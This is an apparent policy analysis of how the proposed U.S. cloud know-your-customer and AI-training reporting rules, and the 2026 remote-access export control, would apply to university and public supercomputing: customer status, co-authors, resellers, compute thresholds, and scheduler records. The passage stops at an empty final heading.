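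The coalition also doubts that the emergency powers statute lets Commerce regulate dealings entirely among U.S. persons. Requiring an American university to check an American professor's account would do that. Commerce could answer that nobody can identify the foreign customers without checking everyone, which seems a fair defense of a brief check.

### When a student goes home

Nationality affects whether someone counts as a foreign person only when they are outside the United States. If the student in Ohio flies home to Shanghai for the summer and logs in from there, they become a foreign person because they have neither U.S. citizenship nor a green card. An American professor on sabbatical in Shanghai is still a U.S. person.

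If the student is only a user on their adviser's allocation, the trip probably changes nothing, because the student is not the customer. If the student holds the allocation, the answer depends on when the university has to determine their status. The proposal requires a provider to determine whether a "potential customer" is a U.S. person, which suggests that status is judged before the account opens. On that reading, the university would not have to verify the student. However, the 2021 order also covers the "maintenance of an existing Account," and the proposal would have providers periodically recheck what customers told them. If status changes with location, the university would have to verify the student as a foreign customer, even for a two-week trip.

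Commerce probably did not intend to require a new check each time a user crosses a border. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security asks whether providers should collect identifying information again when a foreign person uses an account that has been inactive for more than two years. The Bureau would have little reason to ask this if every login from abroad already required a new check. The sensible reading is that the university judges whether a user is foreign when the account opens and again at its periodic reviews. This leaves a gap, since a visitor could open an account during a week in Boston and keep using it from home.

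Tracking people's movements would also be difficult. The proposal requires a record of login addresses only for foreign customers. Most clusters keep such logs anyway, but a student who connects through the university's virtual private network will appear to be on campus. BSA points out that one customer may use a cloud service from dozens of places at once, and it asked Commerce to drop the requirement to record where customers will use the service. Dropping it would save work but leave the provider with one less way to notice that someone had moved.

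The student's location would matter more if the Commerce Department imposed a special measure on a whole country. A student from that country could keep an allocation while living in Ohio but lose it when they went home for the summer.

### Foreign universities and overseas campuses

A foreign university that holds its own allocation is the simplest case. If the University of São Paulo contracts with an American computing center, the university is a foreign customer because it is organized under foreign law and located abroad. The center would have to collect the university's details and verify its identity before opening the account.

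If the foreign university gave some of its computing time to other institutions, it could become a foreign reseller. The American center would have to ensure that the university ran its own customer identification program, and would have to give Commerce a copy of that program within ten days of a request. If the center knew of a problem that the university had not fixed, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. Sharing time among the university's own departments should not make it a reseller, since they are parts of the same entity rather than third parties.

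An American university's campus abroad could count as either a U.S. person or a foreign customer, depending on its legal status. The definition of a U.S. person includes the "foreign branches" of American entities. A campus in Qatar that is legally part of its American parent is therefore a U.S. person, and the customer for an allocation in the university's name would not be foreign. NYU Shanghai and Duke Kunshan University are separate legal entities under Chinese law, so they would be foreign customers of an American cluster, even though American universities helped to found them.

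The preamble excludes foreign subsidiaries only from the definition of a provider, so a separately incorporated foreign campus would still count as a foreign customer. If the campus wanted time on its American parent's cluster, the parent would have to verify it like any other foreign institution.

A branch campus's status does not extend to its students. A Qatari student in Doha is a foreign person, even though the campus is a U.S. person. If the university holds the allocation and the student only uses it, the university is the customer and no one has to verify the student. If the student applies for computing time individually, the student is a foreign customer. Two students in the same class could therefore be treated differently, depending on whether they or their professor applied.

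### Beneficial owners of universities and start-ups

An American customer's account is exempt from the rest of the rules only if all of its beneficial owners, meaning individuals with substantial control or a stake of at least 25 percent, are also U.S. persons.

This test comes from banking. Mayer Brown's *Department of Commerce Seeks Comment on Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024), a law firm's summary, notes that banks have had customer identification programs since 2003 and have had to identify the owners of corporate customers since 2016. The firm thought it would be surprising if such intricate procedures could move wholesale to another industry. Universities illustrate the difficulty because nobody owns 25 percent of one. A private university is usually a nonprofit with no shareholders, and a state university belongs to the public.

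The remaining test is "substantial control", which Commerce has not defined. It asked for comments on what the term should mean. The university's president and the chair of its board are the obvious candidates, and at a foreign public university the minister of education might also qualify. One trustee on a board of thirty probably doesn't have substantial control.

The uncertainty does little harm to American universities, because the people who run them nearly always live in the United States and so are U.S. persons whatever their citizenship. The computing center would still need some basis for believing this. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition says the proposal has no standard for deciding how many beneficial owners an American entity has, short of demanding private ownership information every time. BSA likewise expects that providers will search for the owners of all their customers,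 regardless of size, industry or whether the company is publicly traded.

The test works badly for foreign universities. If the rector of the University of São Paulo has substantial control, the rector is a foreign beneficial owner. The American center would then have to obtain the rector's address and telephone number, and the internet addresses the rector uses to access the account, even though the rector may never log in. The center would learn nothing about the oceanographer who runs the jobs by verifying the rector.

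Commerce could follow the bank regulation, which requires a nonprofit corporation to name one person who manages it but no owners, and which does not cover government agencies. BSA similarly asked Commerce to exempt governments that pose little risk. That exemption might cover a foreign public university if Commerce regarded the university as part of its government.

The ownership test makes more sense for companies. Some subsidized pools of GPUs may admit start-ups as well as academic researchers. Suppose a start-up incorporated in Delaware gets time on one, and 30 percent of the company belongs to an investor who lives in Singapore and is not an American citizen or permanent resident. The start-up is a U.S. person, but its investor is a foreign beneficial owner, so the account is not exempt. The pool's operator would have to collect the investor's details and verify their identity. If the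 same investor moved to San Francisco, they would become a U.S. person, and their stake would no longer rule out the exemption.

Indirect ownership is harder to judge because the proposal gives no method for calculating it. An investor might own 60 percent of a holding company that owns 40 percent of the start-up. Multiplying the two gives 24 percent, just under the limit. But the investor probably counts, because the definition covers someone who "owns or controls" a quarter of the customer, and the investor controls the holding company and therefore its whole 40 percent stake.

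A funding round could also bring a start-up's exempt account under the rules, so a pool that serves a few dozen start-ups would need someone to follow up whenever one reports a new owner.

### Colleagues added to an allocation

For academic computing, the most important question about the definitions is whether users added to a project count as customers, because research projects routinely include people at other institutions and in other countries. For example, a lead researcher in Michigan might add a co-author in Munich, who gets a username and starts work.

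On a narrow reading, nobody has to verify the co-author. The lead researcher is the customer because they contracted for the allocation. The co-author is not a beneficial owner either, because they do not own or control the lead researcher. Some systems require every user to accept terms of use, which could count as a contract. But the account already existed when the co-author accepted the terms, so it is hard to say that the co-author contracted to create or maintain it.

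Frontier could be different even on the narrow reading, because the co-author's university arguably becomes a foreign customer if it has to sign its own user agreement before the co-author can log in. UT-Battelle would then have to verify the university and whoever has substantial control of it.

A broad reading would require the computing center to verify every foreign person who can use the allocation. Several passages in the proposal support this reading. Section 7.300 describes the purpose as keeping records of accounts "in which foreign persons have an interest" and verifying "such persons." In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to beneficial owners "of the Account" and says that any new ones should go through the same identification procedures as the person who opened it. The Bureau also asks about deleting data from accounts "opened, owned, and accessible exclusively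 by U.S. persons," a description that would not fit an allocation with a user in Munich. Section 7.302(f) refers to a customer who "adds beneficial owners to its account," which sounds more like adding a user than selling shares in a company.

The narrow reading is still more likely. Under the definition, a person is a beneficial owner of a customer, and a loose phrase in the preamble cannot change that. Section 7.304, which lists what a provider must tell Commerce, describes adding or removing beneficial owners as a change in "the customer's ownership." The phrase about accessibility appears only in a question about deleting data. The broad reading would also have extreme results outside universities. If a multinational company gave cloud access to 5,000 engineers abroad, its American provider would have to verify all of them. Commerce's estimate of twenty minutes per customer does not suggest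 that it intended this.

But the narrow reading leaves a large gap in the identity checks. An attacker who persuaded a professor to add them to a project could use the same machines as a customer, and the proposal would leave the professor to judge who they were. Commerce may not accept that gap if it finalizes the rule, so a university would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading without asking Commerce to confirm it.

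The 2021 order also required Commerce to specify how providers should verify a foreign person acting as "a lessee or sub-lessee" of their products. A sub-lessee usually has an agreement with the main tenant and pays for part of the property. The co-author in Munich has no such agreement and has paid nothing, so they are more like a guest of the tenant. Even if the co-author were a sub-lessee, the proposed rule contains no separate duty to verify sub-lessees. It deals with indirect users through its rules on resellers.

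Under the narrow reading, the computing center might also have to report someone it had never had to identify, if the duty to report AI training ever took effect. A covered transaction is one "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person," who need not be a customer, so the duty could apply if the co-author in Munich trained a large model on the Michigan allocation. The proposal exempts an American customer's account from all of its rules, including reporting, but the exemption covers an account opened "for use by that U.S. person," and an allocation with users in Munich is not for the lead researcher's use alone.

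### Whether a lead researcher becomes a reseller

The lead researcher in Michigan obtained computing from a provider and let someone else use part of it, much as a reseller does. Under the proposal, a customer counts as a reseller if they offer the computing to a third party, with or without payment.

If this described the lead researcher, they would take on all the duties of a provider. The researcher, not the computing center, would have to verify the identity of the co-author in Munich. A researcher who adopted the center's identification program would still be responsible for carrying it out and could face civil penalties for failing to. A lead researcher based abroad would be a foreign reseller, and the American center would have to supervise their identity checks.

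This reading is unlikely to be right. A research allocation is for a particular project, and someone working on that project is hardly a third party to it. The Bureau also refers to an account or a portion of it being "resold," which suggests a sale. Section 7.301 defines a reseller as a person who maintains a reseller account, so the Internet Infrastructure Coalition's worry that the general word "reseller" in the identification rules might reach other people seems misplaced.

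Some academic arrangements come closer to reselling. A laboratory director might obtain a large allocation and share it among unrelated research groups that each run their own software. Those groups are third parties, and the director is offering them computing time. Because the rest of the proposal covers free services, the director's best defense, that nobody is selling anything, is weak.

Science gateways, which are websites that let researchers run scientific programs on a supercomputer without logging in to it directly, should be less likely to count as resellers. The coalition asked Commerce to confirm that someone who obtains server capacity to build an application is not a reseller if the application's users cannot run their own software. A gateway would meet that description if it offers only a fixed set of programs, but not if users can upload and run their own code.

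### A project with twelve users

An example shows how much depends on which of the two readings applies. Suppose a professor at an American university holds an allocation on Jetstream2, the research cloud that Indiana University operates. The project has twelve named users, including the professor, in the United States, Germany and Brazil. Only the professor agreed to the allocation's terms.

To apply the proposal, Indiana would first identify the customer, which is the professor alone because no one else contracted for the account. The professor is a U.S. person, as an American citizen living in the United States, but Indiana would have to use reasonable diligence to confirm this. It would then look for beneficial owners and find none, because no one owns an individual professor or, in the ordinary sense, controls one. On the narrow reading, Indiana could stop there, having checked one person's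 claim to be a U.S. person and verified no foreign customers.

On the broad reading, Indiana would also have to work out which of the other eleven users are foreign persons.

| Users | Number | U.S. persons? | To be verified, narrow reading | To be verified, broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The professor and three other citizens or permanent residents, in the United States | 4 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
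| Doctoral students on visas, in the United States | 2 | Yes, by location | 0 | 0 |
| American postdoctoral researcher working in Munich | 1 | Yes, by citizenship | 0 | 0 |
| Brazilian doctoral student at the American university, spending a year at home in São Paulo | 1 | No | 0 | 1 |
| German professors in Munich | 2 | No | 0 | 2 |
| Brazilian researchers in São Paulo | 2 | No | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **12** | **7 yes, 5 no** | **0** | **5** |

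The broad reading would therefore require Indiana to verify five people. A test based on nationality would raise that to seven by adding the two students on visas. Commerce estimates that each verification takes twenty minutes, so verifying five people would take under two hours, but a cloud with a thousand similar projects would need nearly 1,700 hours.

The number could also change during the project. If Indiana had to track people's movements, the number would fall to four when the Brazilian student returned to the United States. It would rise to seven if the two students on visas went home for the winter while the Brazilian student was still away.

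Finally, Indiana would have to decide whether the professor is a reseller. If so, the professor, rather than Indiana, would have to verify the same five people.

If the American university had signed for the allocation, the university would be the customer, and its president might be a beneficial owner. As long as the president lives in the United States, the narrow reading still gives zero and the broad reading still gives five.

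On a machine with Frontier's rules, the German and Brazilian universities might have to sign their own agreements. Each would then be a foreign customer, so even under the narrow reading the operator would have to verify both universities and at least one person with substantial control of each. Those people would probably be the heads of the universities, neither of whom is among the twelve users.

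## Which AI training runs would have to be reported

Very few academic training runs would have to be reported if Commerce set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the interim figure in Biden's 2023 order. A cluster of 1,000 H100 chips, which is large for a university, would take about eight years to do that much computation. But Commerce put off setting the threshold, and a lower one could cover ordinary university projects. The largest new government machines could perform 10^26 operations in weeks or months.

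### Covered transactions

Section 7.308 of the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, would require a provider to report every covered transaction it knows about. Covered transactions involve training large models that could help with malicious cyber activity, such as finding software vulnerabilities, spreading disinformation or controlling a cyberattack remotely.

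The definition covers any foreign transaction that "results or could result" in training such a model, so the duty extends to training that may never happen. A transaction can also become covered later if plans change and the run could now produce such a model. Training means any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, so it includes fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data.

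Commerce gives four examples, all of them about companies:

- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a model on an American provider's machines, and the model's specifications meet the technical conditions.
- An American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own computers. It has reason to believe the foreign company will use the credits to train a model of this kind.
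- An American company agrees to train a model that does not meet the conditions for a foreign company. Changes during training then give it reason to believe that the model will meet them.
- An American company trains a model for a foreign one on machines housed in a third company's building. The American company has to report the run, and the owner of the building does not.

The example about the building applies to shared facilities. If the University at Buffalo only houses the Empire AI consortium's machines, for instance, the consortium would probably have to file the report itself. The example about changes during training resembles what often happens in academic computing, when a project runs out of time and asks for more. A center that approved a small run might have to report it after granting the extension.

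### Whether a free allocation is a transaction

Section 7.301 defines a transaction as "any transfer of value," whether proposed or completed. It lists an exchange of value for a good or service, a merger or takeover, an investment, and any arrangement meant to evade the special measures. A free allocation does not fit the list well, since the researcher pays nothing and the university gets no shares or goods.

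A university could argue that the list shows Commerce had commercial deals in mind. Biden's order also refers to a foreign person who "transacts with" a provider, which is an odd way to describe being awarded computing time for research.

The opposing argument, that free computing time counts as a transaction, seems stronger. Time on a supercomputer is worth money, and the operator transfers it to the researcher. An exchange is only one item on the list, so the operator does not need to get anything back. Commerce also treats computing credits as value in its investment example, although the company there receives shares in return. A provider can open an account for a free trial, yet the definition of an account mentions a record of "such transactions," which would make little sense if free services involved no transactions.

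A free allocation is therefore probably a transaction, but when it takes place is less clear. It could be when the center awards the computing time, when the lead researcher adds a foreign colleague, or each time the colleague submits a job. The award is the most natural choice because that is when the center commits the time. If a foreign colleague joined later, the center could treat that as a change in the arrangements.

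### What the provider would have to know

A provider would have to report a covered transaction only if it had "knowledge" of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security bases its definition of knowledge on its export rules. The term means knowing that something is true or substantially certain to happen, or being aware of a high probability that it is true or will happen. Officials could infer this awareness if someone consciously disregarded the facts or willfully avoided learning them. A computing center that suspected a foreign customer of doing a large training run, and told its staff not to look into it, would probably have knowledge of the run.

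This standard does not require a center to investigate every user. But in discussing penalties, the Bureau describes a violation as failing to report a transaction that the provider "knows or should know" about. "Should know" usually covers carelessness, so a center that kept detailed logs and never read them might be at fault. The definition should prevail because it is part of the proposed rule, while the broader phrase appears only in the preamble. The Bureau also asked whether to adopt "red flags" that would create a presumption that a foreign person is training a covered model. If it did, centers would need to watch for them.

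Public providers may know more about their users' plans than cloud companies do. A company can rent a thousand chips from a cloud provider without explaining why, but a researcher who wants a large allocation from a public provider usually has to describe the project to reviewers. If the application gives the size of the model and the amount of training text, the provider can estimate how much computation the run will use before it begins.

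The organization that has to report a run may not have read the application for it, though. Indiana University would not have knowledge of a run on Jetstream2 just because a reviewer at ACCESS did, but it would have trouble defending a policy of never reading the applications.

### The report and its deadline

The proposal would give providers 15 calendar days to file a report, counted from the transaction "or" from when they learn of it. Under a strict reading, a report could be late before the provider knew there was anything to report, so counting from the date of knowledge is more sensible. A foreign reseller would have 15 days to report to its American provider, which would have to forward the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. Providers would also have 15 days to answer follow-up questions or correct a mistake they discover.

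Much of the report would repeat the customer's details from the identification program. If the foreign person is a co-author whom a lead researcher added to an allocation, the center may have only that person's username and email address.

The rest of the report would describe the training run:

- the estimated number of operations;
- the expected start and completion dates;
- training practices, including the type of AI chip;
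- policies for storing and protecting the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training;
- security incidents in the past four years that gave someone unauthorized access to weights or source code, or did other serious damage.

A computing center knows which chips it has and when it has reserved them, but it would have to ask the researchers how they protect their model weights. Commerce does not specify whether the four-year history of incidents should cover the center or the customer. Whoever files the report would have to certify that it is true, correct and complete, even when much of the information comes from someone else.

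### The missing threshold

Commerce planned to set the technical conditions in interpretive rules, which explain how an agency interprets its regulations. The Bureau suggested that one condition could be the amount of computation used in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a very large, general collection of data. No interpretive rule for the proposal was known as of early December 2026.

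Until Commerce published a numerical threshold, the reporting duty would be close to unworkable, because a center would have only the general definition. That definition covers models that meet the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model," which has at least tens of billions of parameters, works across many subjects, and performs well at dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. It also covers models with other "technical parameters of concern," which Commerce does not define. A center can find out how many parameters a planned model will have, but it can't tell whether an unfinished model will be good at a dangerous task such as hacking.

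Biden's order, which Trump later revoked, set an interim test. Section 4.2(c)(iii), as printed in the Federal Register, covered a model that needed more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The model also had to be trained on a cluster in a single data center, with network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part.

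The order also set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. It applied to developers reporting their own models, not to reports by cloud providers. Commerce could still choose a similar figure for cloud reports. That would matter a lot to universities, because 1,000 H100s can do 10^23 operations in about three days.

### How long 10^26 operations would take

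Anyone who knows the hardware can estimate the computation in a training run:

**operations = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × seconds**

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training. It is always well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. An H100, a common NVIDIA chip for AI, has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training. At 40 percent utilization, 1,000 H100s do about 4 × 10^17 operations per second. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they do about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of the interim threshold.

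The table applies the same 40 percent to four public machines, assuming that one project has the whole machine.

| System | Chips | Peak per chip (trillion operations per second) | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University cluster | 1,000 | 989 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 8 years |
| Alps (Switzerland) | 10,752 | 989 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9 months |
| Frontier (Oak Ridge) | about 38,000 | 383 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 200 days |
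| Equinox (Argonne, announced) | 10,000 | about 2,500 | 7.8 × 10^25 | 116 days |
| Solstice (Argonne, announced) | 100,000 | about 2,500 | 7.8 × 10^26 | 12 days |

The chip count for Alps, which the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre operates, comes from *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026). The counts for Equinox and Solstice, two systems planned at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, come from the laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*. NVIDIA (2025) expected Equinox to be available in the first half of 2026.

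Solstice would change the situation most. According to *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy's Largest AI Supercomputer*, a summary in the trade publication DBTA, researchers will use the two systems to train new frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. A foreign partner in such a project could make the run reportable. A run that used all of Solstice could also pass 10^26 operations and finish before the 15-day deadline, so the report might arrive after the run had ended unless the center filed when it awarded the time.

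The interim test's other condition, a cluster with a maximum of 10^20 operations per second, would require about 101,000 H100s. Among these machines, only Solstice would qualify in 16-bit arithmetic. But the order did not specify the type of arithmetic, and chips do more operations per second when they work with shorter numbers. DBTA gives the two Argonne systems a combined speed of 2,200 exaflops, or 2.2 × 10^21 operations per second. That is 20,000 trillion per chip, eight times the figure in the table. At that rate, Equinox would reach 2 × 10^20 and also meet the condition. A new threshold would need to specify the arithmetic or adjust for it, as export controls do with total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its numbers.

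Supercomputer rankings are a poor guide to training capacity. The TOP500 list ranks machines by a test of 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training seldom uses, and it leaves out many of the largest commercial AI clusters. Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, reports that Lux, a machine AMD developed with the Department of Energy, entered the list at number 14 in November 2026. The same edition had the fewest new systems in 33 years because AI data centers take up so much hardware, according to Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*.

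### Models trained on public machines

Training runs on public machines have been far smaller than 10^26 operations. BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, is an early example. Its developers trained it on 384 of NVIDIA's older A100 chips on Jean Zay, a supercomputer funded by the French government. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the model's technical paper, training took about three and a half months and 1,082,990 compute hours. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed, that is about 5 × 10^23 operations, or half a percent of 10^26.

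Apertus is a more recent model from Swiss public institutions. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, estimate that training the larger version took 6.74 × 10^24 operations, about a fifteenth of the interim threshold. It has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. Multiplying parameters by tokens by six, a common rule of thumb, gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations. A center could do the same calculation with the figures in an allocation request. The proposal would not cover Alps, the machine used for the training, in any case, because both the machine and its operator are Swiss.

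The Apertus run also suggests that 40 percent utilization is optimistic. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the training would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, including interruptions. At 40 percent utilization, those chips would perform 1.3 × 10^25 operations in that time, nearly twice the actual total, so overall utilization was about 21 percent. At that rate, all of Alps would need almost 17 months to reach 10^26 operations.

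Alps has many other users, and a project there rarely gets the whole machine. For the next version, Apertus 1.5, the developers continued training the 70-billion-parameter model on 2,048 chips, about a fifth of the total. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports utilization of 20 to 33 percent for the main training stages and notes that Alps limits the chips' power, which keeps them from reaching their nominal peak.

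The size of an allocation may be the simplest way to show that a training run need not be reported. An H100 running at its full 16-bit peak would need 28 million hours to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, and about 70 million at 40 percent utilization. The Apertus 1.5 project had 9 million chip-hours in total, including work other than the main training runs. Even at the 16-bit peak throughout, it could have done only 3.2 × 10^25 operations. At the same speed, an allocation of 100,000 H100-hours would provide less than half a percent of the threshold. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would roughly double the chip's peak and lower the minimum to about 14 million hours, which is still more than the Apertus project had.

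The "could result" wording is therefore less of a concern for most public providers than it seems. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, a center could clear nearly all of its projects by checking the computing hours it had awarded them, without asking what the projects were for.

Commercial developers train models on a much larger scale. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, roughly 75 times as many as Apertus. Developers seldom publish figures for their newest models, but the largest runs of 2026 have probably used more.

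### What a size threshold misses

The amount of computation is a convenient threshold because a center can estimate it before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. But it is only a rough proxy for danger, and its most serious gap for public computing is fine-tuning.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further. Xu and colleagues warn that this can remove protections such as a model's refusal to answer dangerous requests, so they tested copies of Apertus 1.5 with the refusals removed. By the rule of thumb, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^19 operations, which eight H100s could complete in under four hours. A foreign user could adapt a strong open-weight model for cyberattacks using less than a millionth of the interim threshold.

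Whether a fine-tuning run would have to be reported depends on whether the threshold counts the computation used to train the original model. Suppose a foreign co-author spends an afternoon on a campus cluster fine-tuning a model whose original developer used more than 10^26 operations. This could be a covered transaction if the original training counts, but it would fall far below the threshold if only the new run does.

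The proposal can be read as counting either the computation in a single training run or all the computation used to train the model over its history. Commerce defines a covered model by its technical conditions, and the Bureau suggested counting the computation used to pre-train "the model." But providers would have to report the number of operations "used in the training run." If only the run counted, nearly all fine-tuning would go unreported. Counting the model's whole history would produce reports about small and mostly harmless projects, and centers would have to know which model each researcher had downloaded. Commerce would need to settle this before a university could tell whether the reporting duty affected it.

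A threshold based only on pre-training would also miss reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scores on its answers. This stage can improve a model's reasoning considerably, and generating those answers takes additional computation.

Any fixed threshold becomes less effective over time as better methods reduce the computation needed to train a model. In tests with smaller models, Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that their changes to the design and training method improved efficiency by 30 to 40 percent. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026. The full Alps system could train it in about five weeks at 40 percent utilization. Commerce could lower the threshold through new interpretive rules, but each reduction would also cover more low-risk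 academic projects.

Splitting a run between providers is another way around the threshold. Training at two sites at once is difficult because the chips constantly exchange results, and Alps gives each chip a 200-gigabit connection for this. Using the sites one after the other is much easier. A full saved copy of the larger Apertus 1.5 model is about 1.2 terabytes, according to Xu and colleagues. A 10-gigabit connection could move it in about 16 minutes. A team could train at one center for a month and continue at another, and neither center would see the total computing used.

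The proposal has no rule for adding up computation across providers. The interim test would have made splitting a training run even easier, because it applied only to computing power in a single data center, and a split run would not need 10^20 operations per second at any one site.

### What scheduler records show

On most academic clusters, scheduling software such as Slurm records each job's user, project, name, number of machines, and start and end times. These records do not show whether the job trained a language model or simulated the climate.

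One training run can also appear as dozens of separate jobs. On Alps, large jobs could run for at most 48 hours, so the Apertus team had each job submit the next one to the queue. The longest stage of training for the larger Apertus 1.5 model ran in 65 segments. A center that looked at each job separately would greatly underestimate the size of the run.

Adding the jobs together gives a reliable upper limit. That stage ran for 463 hours on 2,048 chips, which could have done at most 3.4 × 10^24 operations at their 16-bit peak. The speed and token counts that Xu and colleagues report imply that it used about 5.5 × 10^23. The limit is about six times too high but still low enough to rule out a run of 10^26 operations. It would be less useful if Commerce chose a threshold close to what academic projects use.

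The pattern of jobs can also reveal a large run. A series of jobs with the same name and user, each using the same 512 machines for weeks, looks a lot like AI training, although some long simulations look similar. Under the knowledge standard, the pattern alone might not amount to awareness of a high probability, but it would at least be a reason to ask the lead researcher.

A center would usually learn about a very large run before it appeared in the scheduler. For example, the Apertus 1.5 team needed a special reservation and more storage, and the center's engineers helped tune the training software. When the team downloaded images for the training data, some requests went to blacklisted websites and set off the center's security monitoring. Staff who had worked this closely on a foreign customer's run would find it hard to deny knowing about it.

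Small fine-tuning jobs are much harder to notice. A job that used eight chips for four hours would look like many others on a busy cluster, and the scheduler would not record which model the user had downloaded. It would not normally record the user's citizenship either, so a center would have to match the jobs with its identity records and login addresses to find out whether a foreign person was involved.

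## The 2026 export control on remote computing

The American export control on remote access to advanced chips, in force since 19 November 2026, already gives some computing centers outside the United States a legal reason to find out who their users are. It does not require a customer identification program, and it has little effect on American universities. It matters more to a supercomputing center in Switzerland or a national AI cloud in Malaysia, which the 2024 proposal would not cover.

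### Identifying customers and restricting them

A know-your-customer duty requires a provider to find out who its customers are but lets it serve nearly all of them, while a restriction requires it to turn some away or get permission before serving them. In practice, a restriction also forces the provider to identify people, just as a shop that may not sell alcohol to children has to check ages even if no law mentions identity cards. But the shop only needs to know whether each customer is old enough, and it has no reason to keep a copy of the card.

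In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed how it reviews exports of certain chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) includes a condition that the final recipient use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that recipients have to vet their own customers and end users, particularly for links to foreign militaries. A Chinese data center that wants these chips therefore has to identify its users, although this duty comes from a condition on the sale and not from a general law about cloud computing.

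### Remote access before November 2026

For most of the history of cloud computing, American export controls did not restrict remote use of a computer. In October 2008, a company asked BIS how the rules applied to customers who store data or run programs on someone else's machines. BIS (2009) replied in an advisory opinion, a letter explaining how it reads its own regulations, that providing computing capacity is a service that does not count as an export. A provider still needed a license to send controlled software or technology abroad, according to a summary by the lawyer DeButts (2014).

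The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) pointed out that the opinion left most of the responsibility with users. For example, an engineer who uploads controlled designs to a server in another country could be exporting them, while the company that owns the server is not. Export law therefore gave providers little reason to ask who their users were. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013) warned that separate Treasury Department sanctions could still bar a provider from serving some users.

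BIS (2014) applied the same reasoning to online stores where customers use a program on the seller's servers without downloading it, and again treated the computing capacity as outside the export rules.

This position became harder to defend after October 2022, when BIS began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. In November 2023, a further license requirement took effect for chips going to any entity with its headquarters or parent company in China, even if the entity itself is elsewhere. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement was still in force. A Chinese company that needed a license to buy 1,000 H100s for its own data center in Malaysia could still rent the same number from a Malaysian company.

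### The new license requirement

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of that gap with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule is 132 pages long and that Commerce used a 2018 export control law to skip the usual notice. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS could revise the rule afterward.

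The central provision, section 744.24 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a license to export controlled chips if the exporter knows that they are for a data center that will give "a significant volume of computing power" to certain customers. The same applies to reexports, which go from one foreign country to another, and to transfers within a foreign country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that these customers are entities whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent company's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea.

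The official text of the rule covers data centers "wherever located," depending on whom they serve. A data center in Norway could therefore need a license because of a customer in Beijing. Johnson instead describes the rule as a limit on sales to data centers in the embargoed countries.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). According to Morrison Foerster, the control covers advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology. It has no minimum share of American content, so it can apply to a supercomputer built in France even if American chips are a small part of the machine. The only use-based exemption BIS describes is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, and research computing has no similar exemption.

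A center that wants to give a Chinese customer a large amount of computing has to ask the American government for a license first. BIS will review applications case by case, and the rule does not ban Chinese customers outright.

The duty to get a license can also arise years after a sale. Suppose a Brazilian research center buys 1,500 H100s to serve Brazilian universities, and two years later signs an agreement to give a Chinese AI company 1,000 of them. The original seller did nothing wrong, but the change of use needs a license. BIS places that duty on the data center's owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer, so the operator of a public computer can't leave export compliance to the company that sold it the chips.

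A data center that was already giving these customers a significant volume of computing before the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions." This unusual phrase could mean that BIS is threatening to block the center's next purchase of chips, rather than treating the existing service as a violation. That would make sense if the older opinions are right that the service was lawful when it began, although Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier arrangements. The deadline is about four weeks after the comment period closes, so a center can't count on BIS to answer its questions in time.

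*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, says the rule "materially narrows" the position in the 2009 and 2014 opinions. The rule does not fully overturn them. BIS still attaches the license to the chips, not to the service. Computing on ordinary processors remains outside the rule, as does any access below the threshold.

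### How many chips reach the threshold

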